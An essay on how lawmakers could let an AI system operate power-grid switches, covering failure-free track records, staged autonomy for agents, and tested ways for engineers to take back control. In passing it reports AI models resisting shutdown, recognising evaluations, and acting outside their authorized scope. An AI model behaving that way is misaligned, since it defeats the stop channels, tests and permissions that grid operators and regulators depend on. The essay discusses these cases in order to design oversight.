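Suppose the law requires 30,000 decisions without a failure. A system that checks a line every second, and each time decides to leave it alone, would meet the requirement in under eight and a half hours. It makes more sense to count the occasions when the system recommended moving a switch, plus those when it should have and didn't. At 40 of these a day, reaching 30,000 takes about two years.

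A wrong recommendation should count as a failure even if an engineer caught it, because the engineer may not be there once the system acts alone. The record also has to distinguish disconnecting a line needlessly from leaving an overloaded line connected, since these errors do different kinds of damage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this problem in a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned move or intervenes. They find that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A better log would contain the software version, the inputs, the driving conditions, the monitor's output and the output it should have given.

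Working out the right answer can be difficult. If the system recommends disconnecting a line and the engineers do it, nobody sees whether the line would have overloaded. Someone has to simulate that using measurements from before the switch opened, and Salako and Muhammad accept that the simulation may not settle the question. The law could count unsettled cases as failures. This could make a good system's record look worse than it is, but it would give the owner a reason to keep better data.

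The definition of failure should stay the same throughout the count, because otherwise an operator could improve its record by relaxing its rules. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of a machine-learned perception component that has to disengage when the position deviates too far. The operators later allow a larger deviation, but the count of failed disengagements still uses the original limit.

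A system can have a long record overall but little experience in some conditions. If 1% of decisions fall in storms, a clean record of 30,000 contains about 300 storm decisions, which is only enough to show a failure rate below about one in 100 during storms. *CUBICS* (2026) presents a method for estimating the performance of machine-learned components in each situation separately. Over 5,000 operating cycles, its estimates for eight kinds of situation stayed less certain for those that rarely occurred. In another comparison, a single pooled estimate put the success rate for detecting people at 65% with almost no uncertainty, which would hide any doubt about the rare situations. A drafter can therefore set a minimum number of decisions for storms, heatwaves and equipment failures. The owner may have to wait years for enough storms, or accept authority that covers only calm weather.

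Decisions made a few minutes apart in the same storm aren't independent evidence. If decisions came in batches of 50 that always succeeded or failed together, an inspector would learn no more from 30,000 decisions than from 600 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can still claim when test outcomes may depend on one another.

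The record should cover at least a year, so that it includes every season. After that, a rolling 12-month failure rate works better than a lifetime average, in which three good years could hide a bad recent one.

### How many decisions are enough

Let *p* be the highest failure rate that lawmakers will accept. If the system's true rate is exactly *p*, and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The law should ask for enough decisions to make such luck unlikely. If it accepts a 5% chance, then

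(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 decisions, *n* is 29,956. A system that fails at that rate or higher would get through that many decisions without a failure at most one time in 20, which statisticians call 95% confidence. This doesn't mean the system is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.

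If the law allows one failure, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05.

Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 decisions, but a test that allows none rejects many good systems. The last column of the table shows how often a system would pass if its failure rate were one in 100,000 decisions, a tenth of the limit.

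| Failures allowed | Decisions needed | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

The law must fix the number of permitted failures before the count starts. If the owner could aim for a clean record and switch to the longer test after the first failure, a system right at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Letting the owner start again after every failure would be much worse, because the same system would have a more than 50% chance of passing within 14 attempts. The regulator should therefore register each attempt in advance and publish any that the owner abandons.

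When safety-critical software fails, developers usually have to remove the fault and then run a new test, which the software must complete without failing. Littlewood and Wright address how long that new test should be. It seems unwise to make it shorter than the original, because the repair may not have worked or may have introduced another fault.

For routine switching, a clause might read: "The system may operate switches alone once the same version has made 47,400 countable recommendations, over at least 12 months, with no more than one failure. It may do so only in weather and network conditions in which that version has made at least 3,000 of those recommendations." At 40 recommendations a day, the system would need more than three years to reach the total. Lawmakers who find that too long could accept a failure rate of one in 5,000 decisions, which would halve the wait, but they should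 make that choice openly.

### Disasters too rare to count

Lawmakers might want the system to cause a region-wide blackout less than once in ten million hours. By the same calculation, the owner would need about 30 million failure-free hours, which would take one installation about 3,400 years and a hundred identical installations 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated for NASA how long testing would take to reveal a failure in a very reliable system. If the system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, even with 10,000 copies on test.

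They also checked whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they fix bugs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Butler and Finelli describe a partial exception for systems that rarely act but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. Emergency load shedding on the grid is somewhat similar, because a simulator can run thousands of emergencies overnight. But the simulator contains only the emergencies its designers thought of, and somebody still has to determine whether each response was right.

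*Conservative Bayesian inference* can reduce the amount of testing by using other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete description of how likely every failure rate is, and a careless choice can add optimism that nobody intended. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for only a few beliefs that evidence can support, and then calculate with the least favourable description that fits them. For a failure-free record and 95% confidence, their result comes to roughly

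*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*) / *θ*) / (*p* − *ε*),

where *ε* is a stricter goal that the engineers aimed for and *θ* is the assessor's prior confidence that they reached it.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Their limit is the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and their goal is 100 times stricter. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. With a limit of one failure in 10,000 decisions on the grid and a goal of one in a million, the same formula requires about 7,500 decisions without a failure if the assessor starts out 90% confident, and 52,000 if the assessor starts out 10% confident.

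The 90% needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simple safety equipment that engineers can verify by established methods, such as a device that brings the car to a stop. For the grid, a regulator could start from the classical figure and lower it only for evidence of that kind, not because the owner trusts its supplier.

A single failure also greatly increases the driving that a conservative assessment requires, because it is strong evidence against a system that people had assumed to be nearly perfect. In an example with one death, the distance that Zhao and colleagues require rises to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million under the classical method. Even unlimited driving without failures can't support a claim that the system is safer than the engineers' own goal.

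Even 90% prior confidence would reduce the 3,400 years for the blackout limit only to about 860. A track record can therefore show that the system rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but lawmakers have to guard against the rarest disasters with hard limits on what the system can switch, simple protective relays and a tested way to take back control.

### Aviation and driverless cars

Aviation regulators solved part of this problem by counting a more common event, in-flight engine shutdowns. A twin-engine airliner needs special approval to fly far from suitable airports, because it may have to reach one on a single engine. Under *Appendix K* of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules, the usual route to approval requires the world fleet of that aircraft and engine combination to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. The fleet's average shutdown rate over 12 months must also be low enough for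 the diversion time the applicant wants.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent in 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The 250,000-hour figure appeared in an advisory circular, described in Federal Register (2003), before the final rule was published in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007).

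If each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one stops and the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 2.4 in a billion per hour of flight. A few years of ordinary records can therefore support a claim that no fleet could test directly. But the calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. Butler and Finelli doubt that assumption for separately written programs that do the same job, and it would be even less safe for two copies of one AI model. The grid's owner could still count small switching errors that would cause a blackout only if a separate, simple relay also failed.

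The aviation rule doesn't require statistical confidence. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours give a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but at 95% confidence they show only that the true rate is below about 0.042. The FAA gets much of its assurance from the investigation of each shutdown. The applicant must report the circumstances and cause, and usually show that a correction will prevent a repeat. After approval, airlines have 96 hours to report a new unplanned shutdown.

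Manufacturers can also skip the service record if they do extensive ground and flight tests, or combine most of those tests with 15,000 engine-hours. That is reasonable for engines because manufacturers have decades of experience with how engines fail. A supplier of AI models would find it harder to justify a reduced requirement.

California grants authority to driverless vehicles in stages. Under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

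These distances are long enough to expose a bad system but too short to establish that a system is good. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would only show, at 95% confidence, that the car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. The two phases total 100,000 miles, less than a two-thousandth of the 275 million miles in the classical calculation for deaths. So the decision depends much more on the *safety case*, a document in which the manufacturer explains why the vehicle is safe and gives evidence on at least 14 topics.

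Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the regulator must find no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. Leaving the term undefined lets officials weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but a manufacturer can't know in advance how much evidence will satisfy them. The rules may also change, since California's Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court.

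Two details of the permit rules would transfer well to the grid. Seven kinds of change, from the automation level to the days of operation, require a modified permit, which can mean additional mileage and paperwork. The regulator can also respond to problems by limiting the fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions. A grid regulator with similar powers could withdraw the system's authority during storms and leave it in place on calm days.

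### Promotion rules for AI agents

Developers have begun to propose similar ladders for AI agents. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, would have an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. It first observes, then drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the first step, each promotion requires all of the following:

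- People corrected a smaller share of the agent's outputs in the latest batch than three batches earlier.
- That share is also below a fixed ceiling.
- If a validated automatic scorer exists, enough of the outputs reach its pass mark.
- A person has recorded their approval.

Demotion is automatic when corrections exceed a limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar. The split between skills is sensible, because a good record in predicting load is little evidence of skill at restoring power after a storm. But the improvement condition would block a flawless system from promotion, because if engineers found nothing to correct in either batch, the share corrected hasn't fallen. A drafter should keep the ceiling and drop the improvement condition.

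The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per arm, and an AI model scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the developers added material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and returned to 0.957 after the software switched to another way of generating answers. Weber and Taneja didn't test promotion. Even 40 outputs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

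*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, requires an agent to complete at least three work cycles before its first promotion, five more before the second and eight more before the last, with an acceptable error rate and no critical errors. With two-week cycles, all three promotions would take at least 32 weeks. An agent is demoted immediately after a critical error or after two consecutive cycles above the permitted error rate, and any team member can trigger the demotion without approval.

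Bara calls the numbers estimates and hasn't tested them in the field. A cycle is also a poor unit for a law, since it could contain five decisions or 5,000. A ceiling based on consequences is more useful. An agent whose errors could cause serious legal, financial or physical harm never gets beyond the tier where people review its output before use, however good its record. On the grid, that would rule out letting the system shed load alone. Lawmakers may find this too strict for decisions that must be made in seconds, but it prevents a system from gaining a dangerous power through a long run of easy successes.

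*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults in Microsoft's cloud and can progress from giving advice to refining their own procedures. Promotion depends on success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, reversals and human overrides. If failures in one category of fault exceed a threshold, the agent loses authority for that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice.

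Malik, who works on the network, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults alone, and that fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, none with an effect that customers could see. He doesn't publish the promotion thresholds, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the results. Up to 500 needless actions in 10,000 may be tolerable on a network with spare routes, but not where each action could cut off a street. At Malik's top level, agents earn the right to change the procedures by following them well, but a record of good repairs is weak evidence that an agent can write good rules.

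*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that authority depend on evidence that is still valid and still fits the situation. Suppose the grid system's record covers temperatures up to 38 degrees. If the temperature reached 41 degrees, the software would reduce the system's authority even though neither the model nor its permissions had changed. Each change in authority gets a new version number, and a checkpoint at the switch rejects commands that the software approved under an old number. Otherwise, a command could wait in a queue and take effect after the system had lost the right to give it.

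Shajari tested the approach only in a simulated trading system. It also depends on people listing in advance the conditions on which the evidence relies, and they will miss some. Still, a law could require the simplest version, in which the AI's authority lapses outside the conditions its record covers. The owner would need engineers ready to take over at those difficult moments.

### When a good record does not carry over

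While the system only advises, engineers keep the grid away from trouble. Once it acts, its earlier commands shape the situations it faces, and some of those situations won't resemble anything in the record. A trial without live control can help. The system sends its commands to a recorder instead of the switches, and inspectors compare them with what the engineers did. This exposes many bad commands at no risk to customers. But the engineers' actions still determine what happens next, so the trial can't show how the system recovers from its own mistakes.

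Wider authority also tends to mean longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes for software tasks at 50% success, but only about 27 minutes at 80%. If METR's curve continued, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds. The data can't support an extrapolation that far, but it shows that an operator can learn little about the reliability it needs from a 50% figure. METR has since revised its estimates, and newer models manage much longer tasks, but a record of single switching decisions still shouldn't qualify the system to restore a whole district by itself.

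The usual remedy is to grant authority in stages. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. In what researchers call *confidence bootstrapping*, each limited deployment supplies evidence for a larger one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that proponents of this practice consider it inevitable and offer a conservative Bayesian method to limit its risk.

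On the grid, the system could start with one substation and 4,000 customers. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 decisions, so the regulator should choose a place where people could tolerate a failure. A good record there supports expanding the system to a larger area, but doesn't show whether an error could spread across the region.

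After a system is updated, its old record may not fully apply. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions probably can't support reliability claims for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain how the models work. Zhao and colleagues allow partial credit. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new one is at least as safe still needs 19 million more. An assessor who is 80% confident needs about 170 million more, far more than the original test. In the grid example, the equivalent figures would be about 2,100 and 19,000 further decisions.

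A full reset of the track record is therefore the safer default, with credit for the earlier record only where testers can show what changed. But if the record takes two years to build and the supplier updates the model every two months, the system will never qualify. The owner could keep an old version in service, with an exception for urgent security repairs. Running the new version on recorded cases can quickly find decisions that got worse, but it tests only situations the old version encountered.

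OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows why an update needs its own examination. In September 2026 the company shelved the model's public release, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This failure could go unnoticed in a count of correctly finished tasks, because a model can finish its task and also do something nobody permitted. The grid's record should count any attempt to act outside the system's permissions as a serious failure, even if a barrier stopped it.

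Reviewers who stop checking can also make a bad record look good. If engineers miss half of the system's errors, 29,956 apparently clean decisions support a limit of only one failure in 5,000. Weber and Taneja recommend regularly planting errors to test reviewers. Bara suggests this for experienced teams but expects teams under pressure to drop the practice first. The law could require the estimated failure rate to be scaled up to account for the planted errors that engineers miss, so that an owner with careless reviewers needs a longer record. Having specialists recheck a random sample of decisions would also help, although they may miss the same errors as the engineers.

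AI models can recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Across random pairs of one test case and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test case as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell the difference doesn't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

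Bad behaviour in a test remains informative, as the GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests. A regulator can therefore treat a failed test as a reason to refuse more authority, without treating a pass as enough to grant it. Tests built from real control-room data are harder to recognise, and most of the record should come from the system's ordinary work, which testers didn't stage. Neither measure helps much with rare emergencies, which hardly appear in ordinary work and look suspicious when testers invent them.

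### Who checks the record

The owner shouldn't hold the only copy of the record, because a few missing failures can decide whether the system meets the requirement. At a limit of one in 10,000, removing two failures from the log reduces the required record from about 63,000 decisions to 29,956. The control room's equipment could send each entry to the regulator as it is recorded, before anyone knows whether the decision was good. Control-room staff also need a protected way to report errors that the log missed.

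Someone then has to examine the entries. Illinois's audit law requires outside checks of AI developers. For the grid, the requirement would also have to cover the operator, because an audit of the developer's safety procedures wouldn't show how often the system picked the wrong switch. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude a dishonest auditor, but enrolment alone doesn't show that someone understands power grids or language models.

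The White House accord lets each company choose its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to please their clients. A grid regulator could choose the auditor instead and charge the owner a fee. The auditor should recalculate the failure rate from the raw log, reassess a random sample of decisions and look for failures the owner left out. A small country may have few people who can do this, and most of them may have worked for the same suppliers.

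In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company can see abandoned tests and early warnings that never reach an annual report. But they may also come to depend on the company for access and grow friendly with the people they assess. For the grid, the regulator should employ the evaluators, move them regularly to other operators and let them report a failure without the owner's permission.

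## Verifying that control can be taken back

Because a good track record can't rule out the rarest disasters, people also need a way to take control back from the AI system, and someone has to check that it works before an emergency. The grid's owner will probably point to a red button on the control-room wall. That covers only one of four things the engineers would need:

- A *stop button* ends the AI system's commands. It does nothing to the grid itself.
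- A *fail-safe* brings the equipment to a safe condition when the system fails or someone stops it.
- A *fallback* is the people or simpler equipment that run the grid from then on.
- *Undoing* reverses what the system has already changed, such as open switches, relay settings and commands it has scheduled for later that night.

An owner can have any of these without the others. If the system changes the settings of 30 relays before the engineers stop it, all 30 changes stay in place. The engineers can restore the old settings only if someone kept a copy where the system couldn't overwrite it. Some effects, such as metal solidifying in a smelter, cannot be undone.

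### Why "off" is not safe

A power grid has to keep running, unlike a lift, which is safe when it stands still and so has a brake that closes automatically when the power fails. Cutting the power to a whole region would stop the AI system from doing further damage, but it would also stop the water pumps and leave hospitals on emergency generators, and restarting the network can take many hours.

Switching off only the AI system is much milder, but it can still overload a line. Suppose the system is moving load between lines, and someone switches it off after it has opened one line but before it has closed the replacement. A third line, built for 100 megawatts, now carries 120.

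Engineers can design equipment to fail safe by shutting down, as the lift does, by holding its last position, with every switch left where it was, or by carrying on in a reduced way under simpler control. On a grid, holding the last position works only while demand barely changes, perhaps for an hour on a mild night but only for minutes at the start of a winter evening. Simpler control, with fixed-rule relays and engineers at the desks, is the only one of the three that can last. It is also the most expensive, because the owner has to maintain a second way of running the grid that it hopes never to use.

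If operators take back control partway through a switching sequence, allowing the AI system to finish would let a possibly faulty system issue a few more commands. It seems better for a separate, simple controller to record how to reverse each step before the system takes it.

### Testing in the right order

A regulator could verify the whole arrangement in five steps:

1. Name the safe condition in terms that an inspector can measure. For the grid, this could mean that every line is below its rated load, hospitals and waterworks have power, and no AI command reaches a switch.
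2. Check that the stopping channel works without the AI system's cooperation.
3. Measure how long a takeover lasts, and compare it with how long the grid can withstand the system's worst plausible error.
4. Repeat the takeover with the staff who would have to do it in an emergency.
5. Test again after each change to the model, the network or the crew.

The safe condition comes first because otherwise the owner can call a drill successful as soon as the AI system goes quiet.

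The second step matters more than it used to. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that some of the AI models they tested interfered with being switched off. The cut-off should therefore not depend on the AI system receiving and obeying a stop command. It should sit between the system and the switches, with its own wiring, power supply and passwords, and the system should have no permission to change it. The same design is worth having even if a grid model would never resist, because a program that has crashed can't obey a stop command either.

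Engineers also need to see the state of the grid independently of the AI system. If the system produces their screen displays, a fault in it can keep those displays from showing that anything is wrong. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as voltage readings or their own senses. It also recommends keeping a list of all AI components and of everything that relies on them. Such a list might show that the relays take their settings from the AI system's load forecast, so stopping the AI would weaken the fallback too.

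The designers also have to decide whether the AI system loses its authority or carries on with no working stop if the cable to the cut-off breaks. Losing authority is safer, and engineers can arrange it by having the cut-off trip unless it receives a fresh signal from the control room every few seconds. But then a loose connector will also force staff to take over the grid when nothing else is wrong. If that happens every week, somebody will find a way to bypass the device.

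### Fifteen minutes against ten

Suppose the AI system begins to overload a line. The engineers need 2 minutes to notice, 3 to decide that the system is at fault, and 10 to transfer control, because they have to log in, confirm the position of each switch and telephone the substations. The line suffers damage after 10 minutes. The takeover lasts

2 + 3 + 10 = 15 minutes,

so the engineers gain control five minutes too late and the design fails.

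The cheapest repair the owner can offer is probably a better alarm. That can't be enough by itself, because the transfer alone takes all ten minutes. The table compares a better alarm with other repairs. The new times in rows three to five are assumptions that a real owner would have to demonstrate.

| Repair | Takeover, minutes | Time before damage, minutes | Margin, minutes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
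| The alarm sounds at once | 13 | 10 | −3 | False alarms |
| The alarm sounds at once and stops the AI system automatically | 10 | 10 | 0 | Needless stops |
| Engineers stay logged in and follow the network, so the transfer takes 3 minutes | 8 | 10 | 2 | A full crew on every shift |
| The lines run with more spare capacity | 15 | 20 | 5 | Less power over the same lines |
| A simple relay relieves the line and holds the network steady | 15 | 30 | 15 | Some customers lose power needlessly |
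| The AI system may not operate this line alone | Not needed | 10 | None to measure | The speed that the owner wanted |

The relay looks like the best single repair, and keeping the engineers logged in would be sensible too. No crew can take over in time to stop an overload that spreads within seconds, so the law shouldn't accept human takeover as a safeguard against errors that fast. The owner should receive the authority only after showing that the relay contains the error. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can grow before operators notice them, and it recommends limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop.

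Averages can make a bad design look acceptable. Suppose the engineers stay logged in and the takeover lasts 8 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about 16% of takeovers will last longer than 10 minutes. To exceed 10 minutes no more than once in 100 takeovers with the same spread, the crew would need an average of about 5.3 minutes. The true figures are probably worse than the bell curve implies, because a forgotten password or an unanswered call to a substation can add half an hour, while no takeover can be more than 8 minutes faster than the 8-minute average.

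The law should set a deadline for humans to take back control each time and count every late takeover as a failure. The clock should start when the fault begins, not when the alarm sounds, so that the results include the two minutes it takes to detect the fault.

### How many drills

The drills should come without warning, sometimes at night, and involve whichever crew is on duty, without the supplier's specialists in the room. After taking over, the crew should run the grid for several hours, because a team may cope well with the first ten minutes and lose track in the third hour, when the evening load rises and the AI system's forecasts are no longer available.

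CISA recommends testing AI systems first on separate test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside live operation, and only then in production. The same order suits takeover drills. Most can run on a simulator, but a few should take place on the live grid on calm days, because a simulator won't reveal faults in the real equipment, such as a flat battery in a substation radio.

If 299 takeover drills produce no failures, the calculation used for track records supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that takeovers fail at most once in 100 times. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, provides a comparison. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and rates rarely needed functions by their average probability of failing when needed. Intertek (2026), a testing company, reproduces the bands, in which SIL 1 runs from 1 failure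 in 100 up to 1 in 10 and each higher level is ten times stricter.

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate they support | Position in the bands | Duration at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 | Bottom edge of SIL 1 | 7 months |
| 299 | 1 in 100 | Border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 | Almost 6 years |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | Border of SIL 2 and SIL 3 | 58 years |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | Border of SIL 3 and SIL 4 | 576 years |

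If the engineers have to take over four times a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means one failed takeover about every 25 years. A rate of 1 in 10 means one every two and a half years. Engineers commonly call a safeguard that weak "sub-SIL", meaning that it reduces risk by a factor of ten or less, according to *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* from HSE, the British safety regulator.

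No realistic number of drills can show that a human crew fails much less often than 1 time in 100. If parliament wants greater reliability, it has to come from equipment. A test rig could trip the electronic cut-off once a minute and complete 2,995 trials in about 50 hours. If those trials and 299 crew drills all succeed, the regulator can be at least 90% confident that the cut-off and the crew together fail no more than about 11 times in 1,000, with the crew accounting for nearly all of that remaining risk.

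The comparison with IEC 61508 has limits. The standard covers equipment, not people. Even for equipment, ABB, which makes industrial control systems, says proving a SIL is "far more than a quantitative exercise", because engineers must also examine the system's structure and its protection against design errors. A regulator can use the bands as a yardstick, but an owner shouldn't advertise a takeover procedure as SIL 1 because it has held 299 drills.

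As with the track record, a test that allows no failures would reject many good crews. A crew that fails on average once in 300 takeovers has a 37% chance of completing 299 drills without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 53% if the law instead requires 473 drills and allows one failure. If five crews share the 299 drills, each completes about 60, which supports a failure rate limit of only about 1 in 20 for any one crew. The regulator should look at each crew's results separately, because customers who lose power on a Sunday night depend on the crew working then.

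Nobody can hold 299 drills after every software update, so the owner could repeat the automatic trials in full and hold 29 crew drills, one a day for a month, while the new version only advises. These drills should concentrate on noticing errors, because the crew's skill at switching carries over from the old version but its skill at noticing errors may not. A more capable model can make mistakes that look more reasonable.

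### What existing rules demand

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people in charge can override or reverse an output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

That covers the stop button and the fail-safe, and reversing an output covers part of undoing what the system has done. But the article doesn't set a takeover time, require a drill, or require evidence that anyone could run the grid afterwards. "Halt in a safe state" also suits a lift better than a power network. A supplier could meet the wording with a system that stops cleanly but leaves three engineers to do the work of ten.

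The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to take back control of AI used in infrastructure. Under the original wording in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which lawmakers have since amended, suppliers of these systems check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. That wording requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that a learning system makes within limits the supplier described in advance. It also allows the Commission to bring in outside assessors later.

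These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines. If a public authority uses such a system, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

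This exemption could matter a great deal for the grid. An owner could install the system as an adviser in 2027 and let it operate switches in 2029. It is at least debatable whether new access rights alone count as a significant change in design, and the owner would argue that they don't.

It is also unclear whether the advisory system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples in which an AI system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, while one that only warns the grid control centre of a coming outage is not. But the same list excludes anomaly detection when a human operator checks the results to help with decisions, which seems to describe nearly the same product. A system that sheds load by itself to protect the lines would probably be high-risk, provided the state has designated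 the grid company a "critical entity", another condition that McCann FitzGerald mentions. The duty to make a takeover possible may therefore begin only when the system gains the power to switch.

Montana already has a much weaker rule in force. Anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, if the system makes or substantially shapes important decisions. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the user develops this policy "after deploying the system", and a plan prepared under federal requirements is accepted instead. The rule doesn't require proof that people can take back control, and an AI system could be controlling the power grid before the policy is written.

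Montana's legislators began with something much better. The original text of Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) had three requirements:

- Users had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.
- Before a full shutdown, they had to consider the disruption it might cause.
- They had to review every year, and test, a policy with a fallback that would keep the facility running without the AI system.

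An amendment replaced all of this with the risk management policy. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms this for the shutdown duty. The bill's main purpose was to protect a "right to compute" from government restrictions, so a strict duty on AI users was an odd fit. The early version also gave examples of a public interest strong enough to justify a restriction, including making sure that people can shut down AI-controlled facilities and return them to human control. The amendment changed that example to making sure that a facility develops a policy.

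The deleted text is a good model for drafters because it accounts for the harm that shutting down can itself do and for the need to have someone keep operations running. Its weak point is the phrase "reasonable amount of time", since the grid's owner could call fifteen minutes reasonable. A better clause would require humans to have control before the system's errors could cause serious damage, and would require the test before deployment as well as every year.

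The guidance from CISA and its partners is the most demanding, but the agencies state that all of it is voluntary. They recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that operators set thresholds for when this happens. They also recommend that incident plans cover how to bypass or replace the AI system. They don't specify how quickly operators should be able to take over or how many drills they should run. A legislature could make much of this binding, but it would have to set those numbers itself.

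### Withdrawal in law and in practice

Passing every drill shows that people are able to take control back, but they also need the legal right to do it and some reason not to put it off.

An expiry date helps because it makes the owner reapply for the system's authority. That authority could lapse after three years unless the regulator renews it on the basis of new drills. Renewal could become a formality, especially if the date falls in January and the owner warns of blackouts. The authority should therefore expire in a mild month and in stages, beginning with the power to cut off customers. The owner should also have to complete a week of manual operation before applying for renewal. If the owner can't, that is a strong reason to start rebuilding the fallback at once.

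An AI system's authority can also shrink automatically when the fallback weakens, as well as when the system's own performance declines. A rule might let the system act alone only while three engineers who have passed a drill in the past six months are on duty. But if two of them fall ill, the rule would leave the remaining engineer without the system's help. So before the system's authority is reduced, the grid should move to a less demanding state, with more spare capacity on the lines. The owner should also have to call in replacements within hours.

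CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the system fails. Suppose the grid has 30 engineers, three on each shift, and the law requires each of them to work one shift a month without the AI system. That makes 120 manual shifts a year out of 1,095, so the system would be off about 11% of the time. An owner who bought it to save money would have some reason to object. But each manual shift begins with a takeover, so the engineers would complete 299 takeovers in about two and a half years. Surprise drills would still be necessary, because a crew that knows about a takeover in advance doesn't have to detect that one is needed.

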